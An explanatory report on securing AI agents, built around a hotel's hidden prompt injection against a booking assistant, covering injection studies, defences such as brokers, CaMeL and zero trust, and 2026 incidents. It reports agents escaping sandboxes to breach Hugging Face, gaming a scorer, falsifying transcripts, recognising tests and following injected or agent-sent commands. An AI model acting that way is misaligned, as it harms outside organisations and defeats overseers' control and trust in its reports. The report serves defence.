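People attacked newer models in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with government institutes and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models from 2025. Each participant controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a web page, and knew which harmful action the agent had to be tricked into taking. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also concealed it from the user in its final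 reply, as Maya's assistant did when it praised the hotel.

The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools such as email and shopping services were easier to hijack (4.8%) than agents that wrote code (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper limit for single-exchange attacks, because real attackers usually can't see the agent's conversation. They ran most of the models with reasoning modes off.

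The 0.5% figure understates the risk, because an attacker can keep trying. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. A dishonest hotel owner can rewrite the hidden paragraph every day and needs only one version to work.

The owner can also practise on a different model from the one Maya uses. In the team's replay test, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other competition models. Attacks that worked on weak models seldom beat strong ones, however, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

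By autumn 2026 the competition's attacks had largely stopped working on the best models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) cite Google's safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model and say that such attacks now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then used 16 AI agents to search for new attacks. The agents worked in pairs, shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far.

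They attacked seven models in 100 simulated scenarios, with up to 320 attempts in each. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to book a tutor, and the attackers try to make it record blood pressure readings as well. The unwanted action was unrelated to the user's request and not necessarily harmful, so a model couldn't rely on recognising danger. The table gives the results when Argon, the strongest attacker, ran the search.

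| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after up to 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Argon's 34% failure rate is per scenario and the competition's 0.5% is per attempt, so the two aren't comparable. Opus 4.5 failed in 35% of the competition's scenarios, after an average of about 320 attempts on each. That is close to Argon's rate, but the attackers and tasks were different, so it doesn't show that the two models are equally robust.

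Stronger attacking models succeeded much more often. Google's smaller Flash models almost never hijacked Argon within 150 attempts, while Argon hijacked a copy of itself in 13 scenarios out of 100. If that pattern holds, an unchanged model will become easier to hijack as attackers get access to better models.

Google switched off the Gemini models' external protections for this experiment, so the results describe the models alone. With those protections on, a smaller attack hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. That attack also used a different model, only 25 attempts and AgentDojo's openly malicious goals, so the protections may not be the only reason the results differ.

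Developers also train models to resist injections. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the training data for Beam, an open model from Reflection AI, included injection tasks from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. Such training probably helps, but it also means that a good score on a similar test is weaker evidence that the model can resist unfamiliar attacks.

A model may ignore injected instructions and still accept injected false claims. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes tests with planted text in the documents from which models write compliance records. On Claude Sonnet 5, text meant to override the model's instructions never worked, and text meant to extract data worked 2% of the time. The average over all kinds of attack was 10.7%, which suggests that false claims succeeded much more often. On GPT-4o, an older model, false claims succeeded every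 time. These tests involved writing documents from synthetic material, so the rates don't carry over to booking agents. But they suggest that the hotel could more easily trick an agent by falsely claiming to be 300 metres from the venue than by planting instructions.

### Instructions from another agent

Maya's assistant may pass the search to the travel company's agent instead of reading the hotel's page itself. That agent then reads the hidden paragraph and might reply that Maya must book the $850 room immediately. The reply arrives over an authenticated connection, perhaps with the travel company's signature. The signature shows who sent the message, but not that the advice came from a stranger's web page.

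Models may be less careful with requests from other agents. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci and colleagues (2025) tried to make 17 models install malicious software on the computer where they ran. In the paper's first version, 7 models installed it when the harmful request was in the prompt and 14 did when another agent made the request, so some models refused the command in the prompt but carried it out for another agent.

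One explanation is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests from people, and a message from another agent looks more like an ordinary step in a job, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It tested only harmful commands, so it also doesn't show that agents follow other agents more readily in harmless matters, such as choosing a hotel. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

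The assistant's software can limit the damage by treating the travel company's reply as information, like a merchant's catalogue, so that the reply can't raise Maya's budget or count as her approval.

### Enforcing permissions outside the model

If attackers can sometimes control what a model does, the model shouldn't decide what it is allowed to do. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, turn this into a test for agent systems. They assume an attacker completely controls the model's output and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority someone explicitly gave it. They work for VotalAI, which sells software for controlling agents, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

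They consider four threats:

- **Confused deputy.** An attacker manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's purposes.
- **Token theft and replay.** An attacker copies an agent's token and uses it from somewhere else.
- **Privilege escalation.** Injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
- **Compromised sub-agent.** An attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than its part of the job needs.

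Dantuluri and Sundi first built a simple agent system that passes one broad bearer token to every sub-agent and tool, and lets the model decide which actions to allow. All four attacks on this system succeeded. They then used different methods to examine three popular agent frameworks and MCP's authorization rules.

| System | How Dantuluri and Sundi judged it | Threats its defaults stop |
|---|---|---|
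| LangGraph | Ran it, with a scripted agent in place of a model | None |
| CrewAI | Inspected its code | None |
| AutoGen | Inspected its code | None |
| MCP authorization | Read the July 2026 specification | Token replay, in part |

MCP gets partial credit for tying each token to one server. The other three leave authorization to developers and don't claim to control it, so the table describes their default settings, not every product that uses them. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a separate audit, which found that LangGraph and two other toolkits don't check each call's details before running it. Because the audit agrees, the result for LangGraph is more convincing than the vendor's own work would be alone.

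Their remedy is a *broker*, a program between the agents and their tools that acts as a policy enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action. Suppose the assistant starts a sub-agent to compare hotel prices:

1. The assistant asks the broker for a token that covers only hotel searches.
2. The broker checks the assistant's own token and issues a narrower one, tied to the sub-agent's workload identity and valid for a short time.
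3. The sub-agent sends every tool call through the broker.
4. The broker checks the token's signature, its limits, whether anyone has revoked it, and whether the caller is the workload it belongs to.
5. It allows or refuses the call and adds the result to a log that shows who delegated what.

No step involves a language model. The working version is about 160 lines of Python and took about 2.6 millionths of a second to make each decision on a laptop. It stopped all four attacks, resisted 11 attempts to defeat its design, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens the team generated.

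In the paper's 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a sub-agent under an attacker's control could perform all 8,100 actions in a simulated environment if it had a bearer token. With the broker, it could perform an average of 1.5.

These numbers depend on how Dantuluri and Sundi built the simulation. The bearer token gave the sub-agent access to everything, and the average of 1.5 is the size of the tasks the simulation assigned. A real bearer token might cover less, and a real task might need more. The useful finding is that the broker kept each sub-agent to its task, and that adding tools to the environment wouldn't have changed this.

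None of the tests used a live model, and the code isn't public, so others can't easily repeat them. One test attack also succeeded against the broker, as its designers expected. An attacker who presented the sub-agent's workload identity could use its stolen token, so the protection depends on the system that issues those identities.

The broker can't stop the $850 booking. Dantuluri and Sundi define a confused deputy as an agent that has authority for an action but uses it in a way nobody intended. A check on authority can't detect this unintended use if the action is within the grant. The claim to have blocked the confused deputy can therefore hold only for actions outside the grant, such as booking the $5,000 suite. Blocking those actions is still useful because it limits Maya's loss to $900, even if the attacker controls every word the model produces.

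The limit also depends on every action passing through the broker, and an agent using Maya's logged-in browser can bypass the broker. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that close such gaps by enforcing rules at a lower level. For example, ceLLMate intercepts the browser's web requests, and AgentBound restricts what an MCP server's process can reach on its machine. The disadvantage is that a purchase reaches a low-level control as just a web request, so somebody has to write down which requests are purchases.

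### Limiting harm within the grant

The obvious defence against the hidden paragraph is a filter that recognises injected text, which stops many crude attacks, but attackers can adjust the wording until it passes. Kurakin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attacks adapted in this way broke twelve popular defences, raising success rates from nearly zero to over 90%. Other designs try to limit what the assistant can do after it reads the paragraph.

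**Checking the details of each call.** Software outside the model can check the arguments of a call, such as the hotel, dates and price, as well as whether the assistant may make bookings. Maya's rules might require a refundable room on the conference dates, costing no more than 20% above the area's average. The software would block the attacker's hotel if its $850 price is over that limit.

Progent, one such system, lets developers write conditions on tool calls and requires approval before anyone loosens them. The first version of the Progent paper (Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Progent cut successful attacks in AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%, with little effect on how many ordinary tasks the agent finished. AgentDojo suits this method because its tools and tasks are known in advance. Maya's assistant deals with hotels that describe their rooms in different ways, and a rule about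 "refundable" rooms works only if the software can tell which rooms qualify.

The rules can also be lost before they reach the service. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The system records this correctly, but then issues a credential that permits the agent to send mail without including those limits. The mail service would accept the credential as valid and deliver anything to anyone. Similarly, Maya's price rule protects her only if the hotel's booking system receives it or if other software enforces it first.

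**Tracking where data came from.** *Information-flow control* uses separate labels to record whether data comes from a trusted source and whether it is confidential. Anything the agent derives from labelled data inherits the labels.

This works well for Maya's passport. Her assistant's software labels the scan as confidential, and a rule allows confidential data to go only to a hotel she has booked. If injected text leads the model to try to send the scan to a price-comparison site, the software blocks the transfer. It checks only the label and the destination, so it doesn't need to detect the attack or determine why the model made the request.

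Hotel bookings are harder because nearly everything the assistant knows about a hotel comes from the hotel. A rule that untrusted text may never influence a payment would block the $850 booking, but also every other booking. Somebody therefore has to allow exceptions, which specialists call *endorsement*, and attackers can try to exploit each exception.

Restricting the form of the untrusted text doesn't remove this problem. Zhou and Zhang consider a system that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer contains almost no information, but it can still cause a confidential document to leave the company. The source therefore needs the authority to approve the release. By the same reasoning, an agent may take a hotel's price from the hotel's page, but it shouldn't rely on the page to judge whether that price is acceptable.

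Fides, a system from Microsoft, enforces such labels throughout an agent's work. Costa and colleagues (2025), who designed it, report that it can complete a broad range of AgentDojo tasks with its guarantees in place. An attack success rate is less informative for Fides than for a filter, because its checks always block attacks that break a rule and always let through those that the rules permit. The guarantee therefore depends on sensible rules and accurate labels, which are assigned by trusted code around each tool. If that code marks a page of customer reviews as trusted, a dishonest hotel owner could put instructions in a review and Fides would treat them as trusted.

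**Separating instructions from content.** CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, makes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. For Maya's hotel it would work like this:

1. One model sees only Maya's request. It writes a short program that searches for hotels, discards those more than two kilometres from the venue, and books the cheapest refundable room.
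2. A second model reads the hotels' pages and extracts the prices, distances and refund terms. It can't call any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks Maya's rules before each tool call.

The hidden paragraph reaches only the second model. It can't add a step to the program, so it can't make the assistant send the passport or book a second room. In AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without them. It also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive.

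That is a fairly small loss, but it may be larger for an assistant like Maya's, which may have to change its plan once it sees what is available. A request such as "do what the organisers' email says" is even harder to handle, because the instructions are in the untrusted text.

The same separation can work between agents. Zhou and Zhang describe a version called multi-CaMeL, in which agents exchange trusted instructions and outside data through separate channels. Maya's assistant would make its plans from text that excludes data from the travel company's agent, so the hidden paragraph could not have become part of a plan if that agent had relayed it as data.

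A lie can still get through because it doesn't need to change the plan. If the hotel falsely claims to be 300 metres from the venue, the second model copies the number and the program processes it correctly. Dantuluri and Sundi mention a related defence that hides untrusted parts of a web page from the agent. It isn't designed to stop attacks that use false data either.

The plan affects how profitable a lie is. If Maya asks for the cheapest suitable room, the attacker's hotel has to offer the lowest price, and $850 probably won't win. If she asks for the best hotel under $900, the attacker can charge $850 and lie about the hotel's quality. The assistant could expose some of the lies by getting the distance from a map service and the reviews from a site the hotel doesn't control.

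## Securing the agent itself, beyond devices and data

The hotel owner's hidden paragraph is an attack by an outsider. In 2026 AI agents also got into other organisations' systems without being hijacked by an outsider, while pursuing tasks their own operators had set. Defences against impostors and thieves don't address this directly, so security specialists have begun to treat the agent itself as something to secure, alongside the devices and data around it.

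### From the network boundary to zero trust

Companies once focused their security on the edge of their network. A firewall separated the office from the internet, and a computer inside could often reach the file server without further checks. This suited a company whose staff, computers and records were in one building, but it worked less well once people took laptops home and companies moved their records to rented servers. An attacker who got past the firewall could also move around the network with little resistance.

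Companies therefore protected devices and data directly. They encrypted laptop disks, installed software that looks for malicious programs, and labelled confidential files so that other software could block people from emailing them out. A thief who took Maya's work laptop would get an encrypted disk, but anyone with her password might still log in from elsewhere.

A *zero trust* system checks each request for access. NIST set out the design in 2020 in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207). A request isn't trusted just because it comes from the office network or a company computer. A *policy engine* decides whether to allow it, based on who is asking, the condition of the device, the sensitivity of the resource and any signs of unusual behaviour. A *policy enforcement point* between the requester and the resource then opens or refuses the connection. Each decision covers one resource for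 one session, so permission to read the company calendar doesn't give access to the payroll system.

SP 800-207 already discusses software agents that help run a network. It warns that an attacker might turn such an agent into a confused deputy, and that agents may face weaker login checks than people.

Zero trust is a good starting point for agents, but it is easier to rely on when the requester is a person. When an employee opens the expenses system, her employer checks her login and laptop, but also relies on her training, her contract and her wish to keep her job. An agent can pass the same technical checks without these other safeguards, and it chooses its own steps towards a goal someone else set.

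*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes *access control*, which governs the data a system may reach, from *action control*, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. Action control applies at the moment the system acts. These terms are the paper's own, but the distinction is useful for Maya's assistant. Permission to read hotel prices is a separate decision from permission to make a booking.

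Protections for devices and data remain necessary. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited authorization may still gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or using a forgotten credential it finds. Supervising the agent more closely doesn't remove the credential, which other people's agents could also find.

### How each part of an agent can change

Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The *harness* is the software that runs the agent's loop. It passes text to the model, turns the model's output into actions and returns the results. The *scaffold* adds tools, memory and other services. The agent's instructions need separate attention because an operator can rewrite them without changing any program.

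| Part | How it can change | What signing or attestation can detect | When to suspend existing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer retrains it, the operator switches to another, or someone tampers with the file | A different file, if the checker has access to it | After any change to the weights, until the operator has repeated its tests |
| Instructions | The operator or an intruder edits them | Any edit since approval | When an edit affects what the agent may do or when it must ask |
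| Tools | The provider changes the description or the code | A definition that differs from the signed version | When a tool gains a new power, destination or owner |
| Memory | The agent saves something it has read | Edits made outside the agent's normal process | When an entry of doubtful origin could affect an action |
| Harness and supporting software | An update, a changed setting or a malicious package | A different program or configuration | When the change affects isolation, approvals or logs |

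A developer can sign a model's weights, and an operator that hosts the model itself can check the signature before loading the file. An operator that rents access to a model never receives the file, so it can't run this check and depends on the provider to announce changes. The check also can't detect bad behavior the model learned in training, because the developer signs the weights after training.

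In the Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research with a companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask model developers to signal material changes, such as further training or a capability upgrade. They ask companies that deploy agents to attest those agents again afterwards.

Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, a system in which a tool's provider signs each version of the tool's definition, including the permissions it needs. If the assistant's price-search tool starts asking for permission to send email, the operator can hold back the new version for review. The signature can't show that the tool's code does only what the definition states. An operator that suspended its agent every time an MCP server changed what it advertises would do so often.

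Many agents also load *skills*, reusable packages of instructions and code. Zhou and Zhang describe two ways to check them. SkillGuard compares a skill's behaviour at runtime against its declared capabilities and the session's permissions. SkillScope replays tasks to find actions that a skill doesn't need, then modifies the skill. It can find only behaviour that the replays trigger.

Memory is the hardest part to check because it is supposed to change. Suppose the assistant reads a web page in June that falsely claims Maya prefers a certain hotel chain, and saves that as her preference. In November, it books her a room at that chain. The model, instructions, tools and harness have not changed. A signed memory entry could show when the assistant saved the preference, but not that Maya ever expressed it.

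Bengio and colleagues recommend checking information before it enters long-term memory and saving copies that can be restored. Restoring the copy from May would remove the false preference, but also every true one the assistant had learned since. They also cite work by Shanghai AI Lab in which particular experiences weakened the safety training of agents that learn from what they do. Operators therefore have a reason to retest an agent after months of use, even if nobody has deliberately changed it.

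An operator could combine the parts that should stay fixed into one identifier:

```
release = SHA256(model + instructions + tool definitions + harness)
```

A company that has tested the assistant could store this value and compare it with the one in a later attestation. A difference would show that something had changed, but not how much the change mattered, because correcting a spelling mistake alters the hash as thoroughly as replacing the model. A sensible rule is to suspend only the authority that the change could affect. If the map service is new, hotel searches should be tested again. A new model could affect everything, so the assistant should ask Maya before every payment until the operator has tested it again.

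### From inventory to retirement

An operator can check only the agents it has listed. NIST notes that a central list is hard to maintain when agents run on employees' own computers under the employees' accounts. A useful entry would record the agent's purpose, parts and credentials, and the systems it can reach. When agents create helpers that last only a few seconds, listing each one is impractical, so the operator could list the kind of helper and identify each copy in its logs. Some governments want lists that outsiders can consult. According to Bengio and colleagues, China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, stated capabilities and certifications.

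The entry should also name a person who is responsible for the agent and has the authority to stop it. Otherwise, staff who receive an alert at night may understand it but think someone else should decide whether to stop the agent.

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which an agent can run programs and change files without reaching the rest of the company's systems. It limits the damage the agent can do before anyone responds. In work on its programming agent, cited by Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network access, because a compromised agent can use whichever is unrestricted to get around the limits on the other. A sandbox also needs some openings, since Maya's assistant can't book a room without contacting the hotel. Every service the assistant can reach becomes part of the boundary that the operator has to defend.

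Behavioural tests show how the agent uses the freedom it has. The operator can present the assistant with a sold-out flight, a hotel that never replies or a shortcut that breaks the rules, and record what it does. Anthropic's Petri automates some of this work. One agent creates the situations and puts the tested agent through them, other models score the results, and people review the most worrying ones. Zhou and Zhang recommend also examining which unauthorised effects remained possible. An assistant might behave well in 500 trial bookings while holding a credential that would let it delete Maya's account, and its permissions should then fail the test.

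Bengio and colleagues want monitoring after release to run independently of the agent, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. They describe an IBM framework whose responses escalate from slowing the agent's tool calls to isolating sensitive resources and finally shutting the agent down. The controls for stopping an agent should be somewhere the agent can't change them.

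An operator that retires an agent has to stop the program, withdraw its credentials and ask other companies to remove any access they granted. The operator also has to find the copies, including saved models and helpers that are still running. It should keep the logs and the old public keys in case of a later dispute.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's technical report names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, the second of which did most of what followed. The models ran as agents in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

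The agents reached the internet anyway. They found credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left publicly exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and software flaws to get into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on dozens of servers, obtained credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. No person had directed them to do this. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

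OpenAI let outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

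Many of the agents had tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to pass without solving them. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for answers, while Wijk and colleagues think it was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked, but it achieved nothing in either case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many agents already had the string they needed to pass, but were trying to satisfy a further check that OpenAI's scorer didn't make.

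In the August reports, Wijk and colleagues found agents that joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task, and OpenAI quotes one agent's reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized." Such text may not reveal what caused the agent's next action, but it does show that the model could identify the boundary. This makes it hard to accept Fortune's (2026) description, in late July, of agents completing a task without knowing that they were hacking. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

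Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. They spent six days at OpenAI, used AI agents they describe as often unreliable to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and allowed OpenAI to redact non-public information. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive, though the two findings may concern different records. Operators would be safer recording actions at a point the agent can't write to.

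### What stronger identity would have changed

Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues separate the effects of weak identity from those of weak containment, so the division in this table is this report's own analysis.

| | What happened | What stronger identity might have changed | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, partly by comparing stolen credentials | OpenAI could have traced activity to particular agents sooner | Hugging Face would still have seen its own users' credentials |
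| Revocation | OpenAI had to shut down whole evaluations and services | OpenAI could have cut off individual agents | Some agents had created administrator accounts for themselves |
| Reach | The exposed credentials let agents write to users' accounts | Credentials tied to a secret key would have been useless to agents that found only the credential | Software flaws took the agents far beyond those users' permissions |

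A scheme such as Web Bot Auth would probably not have identified the visitors to Hugging Face. An agent that has left its sandbox by an unapproved route does not have to sign its requests, and OpenAI's network could have signed them only if the traffic had passed through a checkpoint that signed requests.

OpenAI improved its identity controls shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Its research agents had shared one credential for an internal software service. After agents compromised the service, OpenAI removed that credential from new work on 5 and 6 July. The attack began within a week. Removing the shared credential wasn't enough to contain these agents, but this was a weak test of better identity controls because the rebuilt service still accepted some requests without a login.

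The activity could also have been attributed earlier than the table suggests. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. In late May, a different team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the internal service, but the leaders of the response didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI now plans to define who can pause an evaluation and which signs require a pause.

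OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

The shutdown also showed why inventories matter. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July it found and shut down another saved version that was still receiving a little traffic.

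CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of *alignment* (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) as of security. The events support this, because better containment could have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but they would still have been looking for a way to cheat.

### Anthropic, Medicare and the UK tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. If the traffic had been clearly labelled as Anthropic's tests, the three organisations could have known whom to contact and could perhaps have blocked it. But a better credential for the agent would not have corrected the misconfiguration, which was a failure of containment.

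The same questions arise for a public service when an agent gains access to a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. If the agent uses a person's login, the records will name that person. Giving the agent its own identity would make it easier to attribute its actions and revoke its access. If the agent gets in through a flaw in the website, the portal may never check an identity. In both cases, keeping the agent away from the portal depends on how well its operator contains it and how the agent behaves.

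The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in a set of 122 test runs. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, so an agent that took one unsanctioned action often took another. An evaluator normally knows which agent is running in each test, so stronger identification would add little. It could help the institute stop an agent after its first unsanctioned action, but whether the agent took that first action depended on the agent itself and the limits placed on it.

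### Insiders, software and the limits of permissions

Some of the advice on agents resembles how companies treat employees. NIST wants each agent to have its own identity, and Bengio and colleagues would relax approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable. Treating agents as insiders to be vetted and supervised makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, because the agents started inside OpenAI's own systems, where a security team guarding against outsiders would not have looked for them.

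Comparing agents to employees has limits. A reference from an employee's last job describes the person being hired, but an agent's past record may not describe the agent now in use, because its operator can replace the model overnight or run many copies of it. The threat of dismissal, which keeps some employees honest, also has no obvious equivalent for software.

We can also treat an agent as software whose operators are responsible for what it does. OpenAI chose the test, turned off safeguards and let the evaluations continue after an alert. Calling the agents rogue employees could make those decisions seem less important than they were. But treating agents as software is difficult in practice, because engineers normally check a program against a description of what it should do, and nobody can write a complete description of what an agent will try when its task turns out to be impossible.

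A reader commenting on NIST's post makes a third argument, that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. The $850 hotel booking, for example, was within the assistant's permissions. The Hugging Face attack suggests that permissions can fail to control even access, if the agent can exploit a flaw in the software that enforces them. This is a good reason to supervise what agents do, but not to relax their permissions, because an agent with fewer permissions still has more work to do before it can cause serious harm.

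These positions can be combined. Operators should take responsibility for their agents as they do for other software, and supervise them with some of the caution they would apply to a new employee with access to the safe.

### Traceable identity and evidence from tests

The Singapore Consensus gives identity a central but limited role. The main report has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and follows a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Its companion report lists *traceable identity* second among ten principles for managing agents. Each agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier and non-transferable credentials limited in scope and duration. These should help people check which agent they are dealing with, trace actions back to the right agent, and intervene when something goes wrong.

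Bengio and colleagues present the companion report as exploratory. It draws on research, developers' documentation and government guidance, so it is stronger evidence that organisations agree on traceable identity than that such identity prevents harm. The other principles reflect this by calling separately for testing before release, monitoring in use and a reliable way to stop an agent.

An agent's identity could be linked to evidence of good conduct. For example, a testing company could sign a report that includes an AI assistant's release identifier, and a hotel that receives a booking request from the assistant could check that it is the release that was tested. The hotel would still need to decide whether the results apply to its own booking system.

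Small tests can miss unsanctioned actions, which is one reason for caution. In the UK institute's tests, 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, contained one. If each run had the same independent 8% chance, an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 43% chance (0.918¹⁰) of seeing none. Even 300 runs without a problem would show only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about 1%. An operator handling 10,000 bookings a day could still have nearly 100 with unsanctioned actions.

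That calculation also assumes that the new setting resembles the test, which is often untrue for agents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when OpenAI used the harness and instructions from Codex, its programming product. This is encouraging for Codex users, but it also means that a test of the same model in a different harness could overstate or understate the risk by a factor of 100.

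OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the unauthorised message board when allowed to reason for longer, so a ten-minute test may miss what an assistant would do during a night of failed bookings. Bengio and colleagues add that some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. They warn that it is difficult to predict an agent's behaviour in use from tests before release, and call for research into evaluations that work even when models recognise them.

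An operator can generalize more safely from a failed test than from a successful one. If the assistant sends Maya's passport to a stranger in one realistic test, the operator knows it can happen and should find out why before going further. After a hundred tests without such a failure, the operator still can't be sure what the assistant would do with an unfamiliar hotel, another tool or a longer task.

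Good results can still justify starting with limited permissions. The assistant's operator might let it search a new booking system and make only refundable room reservations, and compare its choices with what customers asked for. The operator would allow non-refundable bookings only after the assistant had a long enough record on that system. If the operator then replaced the model, the assistant would be limited to refundable reservations again.
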